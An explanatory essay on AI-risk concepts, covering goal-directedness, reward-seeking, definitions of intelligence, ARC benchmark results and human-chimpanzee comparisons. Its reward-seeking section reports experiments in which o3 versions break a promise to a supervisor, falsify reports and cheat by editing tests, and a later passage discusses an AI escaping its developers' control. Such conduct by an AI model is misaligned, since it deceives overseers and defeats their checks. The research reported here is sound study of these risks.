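### An AI that makes left shoes

Examples may work better than definitions. One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* pointed out that most people who try to define "optimization pressure" will produce a definition that doesn't match how they use the term, even if their intuitions are sound. They recommended asking for a typical example and using it throughout the argument.

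Someone who says that unbounded optimization wants to take over the world might give the example of a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. If a large pool of resources isn't yet being used for shoemaking, the AI could presumably make more shoes by using it, so it will try to.

The argument's premises are now much easier to see, and the commenter picked out two. The first is that all else is equal, whereas in reality people whose resources were seized might shut the factory down, leaving the AI with fewer shoes. The second is that the AI wants things, and a sceptic can ask which actual or planned system might want as many left shoes as possible.

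The argument also depends on the AI having a goal with no upper limit and no early deadline. An AI that only wanted to fill an order for 10,000 left shoes by Friday would have little use for the rest of the planet's resources. The AI must also be able to get those resources, which depends on its capability rather than on what it wants.

The technique's weakness is that whoever supplies the example can build the conclusion into it. An insatiable desire for shoes already contains most of what the argument was supposed to establish. With the contract negotiator, it is much less clear why the system would want more resources once both sides have signed. Trying more than one example therefore helps, including one chosen by the other side, although the commenter thought that having any example at all gives about 80% of the benefit.

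### Why a question can seem fake

Turner found it odd that people say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure exactly what these are, and so plan to work on clearing up the confusion. A commenter compared them to someone who points at a spot on a blank map and says a dragon is there, but admits to never having seen a dragon and not knowing exactly what one is. This person plans to settle the matter by thinking very hard and listing probable subspecies.

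The comparison helps explain why a question such as "Will advanced AI be a goal-directed optimizer?" can seem fake. Without an example, a reader can't tell what an answer would look like or what observations would favour one answer over another.

However, a question can give this impression for different reasons. The term may have no referent, as with the dragon, or it may have one that nobody has identified yet. To show that there is no referent, someone has to say what would count as one, then look where it should be and not find it. If nobody has said what would count, that work remains to be done, and the lack of an answer is not evidence either way about whether the term has a referent.

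One commenter noted that AI agents are already well described as pursuing goals, just as something is well described as a chair if it has the right shape and people sit on it. Their goals are mostly instructions in plain language. Turner agreed that people will eventually have AIs that do certain tasks autonomously, but doubted that these AIs will have the internal structure that older theories of AI risk assume. "Goal-directed optimizer" can mean either an AI that does tasks autonomously or one with that internal structure, so evidence of autonomy may appear to support a theory about how AIs work inside.

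At one point Turner renamed that theory "worldview-421 speculation", much as McDermott would have advised, and nobody would assume from this name that the theory must turn out to be relevant. Another commenter gave reasons for taking it seriously that don't depend on what it is called. The commenter argued that people will want to hand over the pursuit of their goals to something more capable than themselves, and that competition may push them to do it before they are ready. These are claims about people and markets, and one can look for evidence about them.

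### Ambiguous steps in the basic argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), written by Katja Grace (2022) for the research project AI Impacts, has the clearest examples of words that change meaning partway through an argument. In Grace's summary, the basic case is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans.

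The first problem is the term "goal-directed". In one exact sense it means utility maximization, which is always choosing the action with the best expected outcome according to a fixed scoring of outcomes. For many such scorings, a maximizer has a reason to control everything that might be useful. Grace gives the example of two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they may still fight over energy.

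The reasons for expecting goal-directed AI often support only a much weaker kind of goal-directedness. Companies want systems that can achieve an objective without a human planning each step. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could reliably tidy a house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways of tidying or try to make itself pursue tidiness more consistently. If systems that maximize an objective are as dangerous as the argument for AI risk implies, customers also have a reason not to buy them.

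Some theorists argue that an inconsistent agent will tend to correct itself until it maximizes a utility function. Grace doubts that this always works. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular, so the change hasn't helped. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than improvements, but doesn't know.

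"Fragile" causes a similar problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, could lead to a terrible future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. They make small errors throughout the face, and the argument about missing components doesn't show that small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic.

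"Human-level" can refer to what one person can do or to what people achieve together. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. That difference comes mostly from other people's discoveries. An AI somewhat smarter than any individual would still be far from matching the hundred thousand people who worked for years on the first atomic bomb.

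Grace described a gap as "not necessarily unfillable", thought that some could probably be filled, and did not claim to have refuted the case for AI risk. For each gap, Grace also described what the world might look like if it mattered, which gives both sides something to check. If the ambiguity of "goal-directed" matters, for example, we should see AI systems that plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but don't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. Another description is less accurate now that developers train models to act as agents. Grace imagined an economy where most of the demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turned inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. It is now more useful to ask what agents do when their task conflicts with something else.

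### Wanting without evolution

The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that we take the idea of wanting from biology and apply it to AI. Every intelligent creature we have known descends from organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so each of its mental abilities exists because it served survival and reproduction. We therefore naturally expect anything intelligent to protect itself and compete for resources.

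Training algorithms select parameters that do well on tasks, and researchers select designs and training methods that produce useful systems. Neither kind of selection requires an individual system to preserve itself. Many AI products are also temporary combinations of several models, so it is unclear what "self" they would preserve. Drexler expects AI systems, by default, to apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. He compares their development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which humans selected for usefulness at the expense of fitness in the wild.

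In a well-known argument for AI risk, Nick Bostrom claimed that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any final goal, so a wide range of AIs would seek them. The argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, and Drexler also complains that many people drop this condition and apply the conclusion to anything sufficiently intelligent. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes the "goals" of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, from the narrow targets of digital systems.

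This shows that we can't infer a survival drive from intelligence alone. AI systems could still have such drives, and Drexler lists several ways they could acquire something similar. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns. Reinforcement learning, certain designs and economic pressure could also produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. Drexler calls these risks contingent and thinks developers can reduce them, for instance through training and limits on what a system may do. If the risks are contingent, we have to measure how large they are.

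Some of the people who expect AI to be dangerous also use "want" in a sense that doesn't depend on biology. The full title of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) adds "in the behaviorist sense", so "wanting" there refers to what a system does, not what it feels or how it evolved. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, describes the two as arguing that we can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires even if it has none. Drexler's history of evolution doesn't refute that, but anyone who uses "want" this way has to say which behaviour they expect and in what circumstances.

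### An experiment on reward-seeking

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have given the claim that "the AI wants reward" a specific meaning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They cite earlier work by Turner for the point that a model can get high rewards without having any idea of reward. Such a model would not count as reward-seeking under their definition.

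Normally we can't distinguish a model that tries to please the grader from one that tries to do what its users want, because the grader rewards what users want. The experiment separates the two by changing what the model believes. Python programmers can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer "for-loop", and the choice is largely a matter of taste. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

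grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model's behavior agrees with the grader. The researchers averaged across habits and tasks using log-odds instead of percentages, so that a change could still register in a habit the model already showed nearly always or nearly never.

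The researchers used such an elaborate design partly because the model might have recognized a test if they had simply written the preferences into the prompt. GPT-5.5 did recognize a test in such a case, when it chose the users' style. The documents also had to make the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions.

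To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known loyalties: one to the grader, one to users and one to OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right loyalty. For the model loyal to the grader, the gap in favour of the grader over users was 81 percentage points on short Python tasks. The model loyal to users, however, leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because its training had been less effective. The researchers also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had taught them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

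The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, their behaviour changed comparatively little, so they had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

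In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
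|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks made little difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped the lying. One explanation is that the model already assumed that graders care about finished tasks. The early and late versions differed in a similar way in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

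The results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The extra training may have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training method many times before they got reliable results, so if the method found nothing in a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the method was responsible.

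In the 2024 dispute, the experiment shows that the question of whether an AI wants reward can be about something real. It also counts against Turner's expectation that AIs probably won't optimize the reward, at least for the late versions of o3 on these tasks. But Turner was right that being trained with rewards is different from seeking them. The early version had also gone through some reinforcement learning, yet its beliefs about the grader affected its honesty much less. Whether a model trained with rewards seeks them therefore has to be measured and can't be inferred from the word "reward".

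Cotra's argument depends on more than this. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval only so that developers won't modify it. The two might behave very differently when no grader is watching. The tests also offered the models small gains, such as finishing a programming task by breaking a promise. Nobody has shown with this method that a model would try to take control of the grading process from the people who run it.

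## Intelligence defined as general performance and as efficient learning

"Intelligence" is a much broader property than reward-seeking, which researchers could define by one comparison of behaviour. Two well-known attempts to define intelligence exactly disagree about what it is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter equate it with performing well in many different environments, while François Chollet equates it with learning new skills from little experience. A system that has practised every task extensively could do very well by the first definition and badly by the second.

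### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter, AI researchers who both later worked at Google DeepMind, collected definitions of intelligence from many academic fields for *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They boiled these down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

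The agent, π, is a complete rule for choosing the next action after any series of events. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

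The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for one environment is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 20 bits, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so success in the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the justification by Occam's razor.

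A specialist such as Deep Blue would score close to zero. Learning raises an agent's score, because the agent doesn't know at first which environment it is in and loses reward while it finds out. But the formula doesn't measure learning itself. An agent with the right habits built in scores at least as well as one that had to learn them, and the formula sets no limit on how much computation either one uses.

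### Why nobody can calculate it, and why the ranking can change

To calculate K(μ), we have to know that no program shorter than the one we have found simulates the same environment. Some of the shorter candidates will still be running when we check them, and no general method can determine whether a program will eventually stop. We may therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever learning that we have reached the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

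*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype test that avoids this problem by sampling. The test generates random programs in a very simple programming language, lets an agent interact with each one, and averages the rewards. Short programs are generated more often, so they automatically get more weight in the average. The prototype was good enough to compare some simple learning programs.

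K(μ) also depends on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose that only two environments matter, a maze and an auction. One agent earns the full reward in the maze and nothing in the auction, and a second agent does the opposite. In a language where the maze takes 10 bits and the auction 12, the first agent is four times as intelligent as the second. Using a language that swaps these lengths reverses the result.

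Theorists call the chosen language the reference machine. The choice hardly matters for many purposes, because program lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of language can affect an agent's score in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For an agent that always presses the same button, we can design a language in which by far the shortest program describes a world that gives high reward as long as the agent keeps pressing that button, and no reward ever again once it tries anything else. This world gets most of the weight in the sum, so the agent scores almost as high as any agent can. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accordingly makes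 the choice of weighting an explicit part of its definition.

Nobody would pick such a rigged language in practice, and rankings in ordinary languages may often agree. But defenders of the formula have no agreed principle for telling a natural language from a rigged one, and they would need one. Choosing a baseline distribution for optimization power raises the same difficulty.

### Skill divided by what it took to get there

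In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued that performance alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill to almost any level with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

Suppose that two AI systems get equally good terms from the same experienced buyer, one after a million practice negotiations and the other after ten. Chollet would call the second more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. Leaving out some details, the definition is

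intelligence = average over a range of tasks of: generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the information it took in while learning. The full definition also weights tasks by importance and requires the system to reach a stated level of skill. Chollet proposes comparing systems over a stated range of tasks, such as those people can learn, rather than across all conceivable worlds as Legg and Hutter do.

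Chollet's formula also measures information by program length, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Someone who learns nothing new but gives wise advice from long experience seems to be a counterexample.

### A puzzle to solve

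Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical stand-in for the formula. The small puzzle below uses the same rule as an ARC puzzle that Willison (2024) described. The example shows a grid before and after a hidden rule has changed it. Dots are empty cells, B is blue and R is red.

```
Before              After
. . . . . . .       . . . . . . .
. . R R . . .       . . B B . . .
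B . R R . . B       B B B B B B B
. . . . . . .       . . . . . . .
. . . . R R .       . . . . R R .
```

The task is to apply the same rule to this grid:

```
. B . . . . .
. . . . R R .
R R R . R R .
R R R . . . .
. B . . . . .
```

The rule is to join the two blue squares with a line and turn blue any rectangle that the line crosses. Here the line runs down the second column, so the left rectangle turns blue and the right one stays red. (With a single example, one could also guess that the rule picks out the higher rectangle. Real puzzles usually have several examples, which rule out most such alternatives.)

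The design follows from the definition. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help, and the solver's only experience with that rule is a few examples. To equalize prior knowledge, the puzzles use only ideas that nearly everybody has, such as the idea that a block of red cells is one object. They use no language or facts about the world.

### From 20% to saturation

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence"), remained unsolved for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Programs in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% by training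 further on each puzzle's examples during the test.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% with a computing budget of up to $10,000. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different version.

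People find the puzzles easy, but less easy than the usual summary implies. When Solim LeGris and colleagues tested people on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, the average participant solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people and reports that humans can solve 100% of it, meaning that each puzzle was solved by some people, though a typical person would still miss many.

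At first, higher scores on ARC-AGI-2 cost much more. ARC Prize listed the 2025 competition winner at 24% for $0.20 a puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20, and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for about $30. Within a year, high scores had become much cheaper. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition winner scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 87.22% in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, with no internet access.

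ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time, so a player who tries everything at random scores poorly.

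The best models scored below 1% at first. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

| Test | Released | Early AI result | Best official result by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 98.5% (several models) |
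| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 100% (GPT-6.2, with its developer's memory system) |

The results in the last column come from ARC Prize.

### How much the test setup matters

The memory system noted in the table affects the score. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes during a game. In the other setup, the "provider adapter", it keeps its earlier reasoning and shortens long conversations automatically. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% in the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. The adapter run cost less because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it.

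The difference affects comparisons over time. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models had different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

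OpenAI had already criticized the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning, and its overall benchmark score rose to 38.3%.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are available to any customer and weren't developed for the test, provided that the settings and cost are clearly reported. This seems reasonable, since people who had to forget their reasoning after every move would also do badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they were slow learners. But the score then measures a model together with its memory system, so anyone making a claim about "the model" has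 to specify which memory system was used.

### What the high scores established

Chollet called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". In January 2025 he interpreted it more narrowly, saying that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has some fluid intelligence, meaning an ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but that passing gives little information about how much it has.

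Good evidence supports the modest reading. Scores barely moved during years of building bigger models, then rose sharply once models could reason before answering. The foundation adds that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. In its view, the test detected a new ability before that ability made AI coding tools widely useful. If so, the scores predicted something about performance outside the puzzles, which is one sign of construct validity. But this is a single case, and the foundation identified it afterwards.

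Later scores are harder to interpret because the definition divides by experience, and the test doesn't measure how much experience a model already has. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

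Its evidence includes Gemini 3's reasoning about grids that it received as plain numbers. The instructions didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's colour code. The model must have been trained on ARC material. This undermines the assumption that it started with only a few examples, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles or couldn't have solved them without that training. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* draws the harsher conclusion that newer methods overpowered the test.

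*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. If intelligence is efficiency, those systems should get very different scores.

ARC-AGI-3 deals with part of this by counting actions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. This is strong evidence that Astra learns quickly within a game. But the count excludes the thinking a model does between moves and all its training. Developers also had six months in which they could have generated practice games, so it is unclear how much of Astra's ability came from earlier practice on similar games.

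*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Using interactive games instead weakens this objection but does not remove it, since success at the games may still be little evidence of an ability to learn, say, a new branch of law.

### Whether the test keeps moving

Each time AI systems have come close to passing one version of ARC, the foundation has had a harder one ready or in preparation. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether AI can invent new ideas. A critic can say that no result will ever count as success. If so, the tests can't provide evidence that machines have become intelligent.

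One reply is that scientists normally revise their instruments, as they did the thermometer. In his 2019 paper, Chollet also listed weaknesses of ARC, including that nobody had yet established its validity, and expected to refine it. A test can no longer separate the leading models once they all score above 90%, so replacing it is sensible whatever one thinks of AI.

The reply works for the change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, which kept the same format but required deeper reasoning, but it works less well for the series as a whole. New thermometers were supposed to measure the same quantity as the old ones, whereas ARC's tasks have moved from finding rules to exploring and setting goals, and will soon move on to invention. The foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, which it calls a moving target. A test designed to find whatever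 AI still can't do will always make AI look deficient, so a low score on a new version isn't evidence that earlier progress was illusory.

The interpretation of a pass has also changed. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. The newer interpretation, that the solver has more than zero fluid intelligence, is a much weaker claim. The revision may have been right, given what o3 could and couldn't do, but the 2019 claim still counts as a failed prediction about the test.

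For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation did better. It stated in advance that a system would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency on games it was seeing for the first time, averaged over all the private games. The adapter results of late 2026 meet that standard or come very close. They don't meet the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

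### Learning efficiently or just performing well

Many arguments about AI risk assume only that a system performs well, not that it learns efficiently. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whether it learned how from ten examples or ten million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, yet OpenAI reports that it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Anyone who took the ARC score as a limit on what the model could do would have badly underestimated it.

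Legg and Hutter's definition measures performance, but it gives most weight to environments with very short programs, which have little bearing on risk. A program that simulates a particular bank, with its staff and computer systems, would be extremely long, so an agent's success there would hardly affect its score. An agent could be mediocre at simple games and still be dangerous at the bank.

Efficient learning matters more for the claim that AI could defeat people in situations it wasn't trained for. A system trying to escape its developers' control couldn't practise many times, because they might shut it down after the first clumsy attempt. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant because it counts the actions a system takes in an environment it hasn't seen before. The results remove one reason for doubting the claim, the belief that AI systems always need a lot of trial and error in a new environment.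 But the games let players undo moves, and no human opponent tries to stop them. A high score also doesn't show that a system would try to escape.

How efficiently AI learns also affects how much warning people would get of dangerous skills. The foundation argued in April 2026 that reasoning models could automate work only where they had enough background knowledge and a reliable way to check answers. Companies would have to pay for both in each field, so dangerous skills would appear mainly where somebody had invested in them, and regulators would know roughly where to look. A system that learned from a few attempts could acquire such skills after its release, in fields where its developers had neither trained nor tested it.

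## Comparing AI with chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein

People who warn that AI will become "smarter than humans" tend to explain the phrase with a comparison rather than a formula or a set of puzzles. They say such an AI would be to us roughly what we are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as ours, yet humans have landed on the Moon, and whether chimpanzees still have forests to live in depends on human decisions.

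Yudkowsky drew this comparison as a scale in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life we picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because humans are the only minds we deal with socially. For thinking about AI, Yudkowsky preferred a longer line that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then to the village idiot and Einstein, who are close together, and continues far past Einstein. Nick Bostrom used a similar chart in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

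People draw two conclusions from the chart. One is that a small difference between minds can produce an enormous difference in power, so an AI only slightly beyond Einstein might be far more powerful than we are. The other is that AI will pass through the human range quickly because the range is so narrow. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that this speed matters because the width of the range determines how much time we will have between AI that can affect the economy and AI that can threaten human survival.

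However, it is unclear from the chart what distance along the line represents. It could be a difference in brain structure, in performance, or in the work it takes to build such a mind. The village idiot and Einstein are close in brain structure. But AI would pass quickly from one level to the other only if building the two minds also took similar amounts of work, which is a separate claim.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

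If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes on every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares this idea with the idea that humans have evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from each other. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Some tasks were about physical objects, and others were about what another individual was doing or wanted.

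| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward that moves out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

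Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, and each group was better at some of them. The social tasks separated children from apes much more clearly, above all the one that required learning from a demonstration. (The physical and social averages are not comparable with each other, because lucky guesses were possible on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.)

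This fits the idea that a narrow difference between minds can lead to a large difference in power. Herrmann and colleagues think that children use their social skills to learn what the people around them know, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. But if they are right, humans reached the Moon mainly because knowledge accumulated over many generations, not because each of us reasons so much better than a chimpanzee.

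The results have other possible explanations. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers had already matched much older animals on physical tasks. The children will pull ahead on these tasks too as they grow up, and the experiment can't show how much of that will come from culture and how much from further brain development. The children also did better on three tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward must be. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

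Another concern is that humans designed and ran the tests. But earlier studies that used the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better when their partner was another ape.

### Whether AI can repeat the human jump

If culture explains much of humanity's rise, comparing chimpanzees with humans is a weaker guide to what AI will do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a written conversation in late 2021. Ngo had once found it fairly compelling that AI would shoot ahead because humans had done so by biological standards. After looking into the details, he thought that a "sharp cultural shift" had caused part of the human jump and that nothing similar would happen when people train AIs. A language model learns from humanity's writings from the start, so it can't acquire culture a second time.

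Yudkowsky replied that AI would have other advantages over humans. Nobody can enlarge a human brain or connect it directly to another one, but developers could probably run more and more of an AI and let the parts work together. He called this "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo objected that it was difficult to improve a trained network by giving it more computation. That was a fair point in 2021, but it no longer holds. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved more ARC puzzles when it had more computation for reasoning about them.

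Yudkowsky also argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds. Human history had one around communication or culture, and in his view we imagine a smooth path for AI only because we don't know the details yet. This is a good reason to be unsure that progress will be smooth. But without a specific threshold to look for, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the argument.

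Ngo answered that people would smooth out the thresholds by doing whatever AI still can't. If an AI can write software but not test it, for example, a company can hire someone to test it, so the AI becomes useful before it can do the whole job. Ngo suggested that early humans, who had no such help, would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would happen. He expected companies to make money from AIs that each added one new ability to a mostly human industry, but he expected the overall effect on the economy to stay small until AI could bypass human industry altogether.

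In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already considered whether culture was a one-time gain. We can't credit the Moon landing entirely to better brains, because humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. If humans have already crossed a threshold by becoming able to accumulate knowledge, AI can't gain as much by crossing it again.

But humans may have only just crossed that threshold. We pass on skills slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AIs could copy a complete skill from one system to another. Yudkowsky imagined thousands of telepathic Einsteins. He then considered the reply that going from no sharing to a little might matter much more than going from a little to perfect sharing. He answered that the printing press arrived long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought larger gains than either. This is the only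 historical evidence in the exchange. It suggests that better sharing can keep bringing gains, but it doesn't show how much AIs would gain from copying skills.

### What growing brains say about the value of thinking

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky also looked for evidence in the size of our ancestors' brains. By his figure, the human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's (Herrmann and colleagues say roughly three times). It uses about 20% of the body's energy. Evolution should divide energy between organs so that a little extra would add the same reproductive benefit in any of them. If extra energy helped more in the immune system than in the brain, for instance, natural selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems.

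Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink to save energy, just as someone whose room is already bright enough will use efficient light bulbs to cut their bill. If extra thinking is valuable enough, the brain should grow instead. Economists call this second pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

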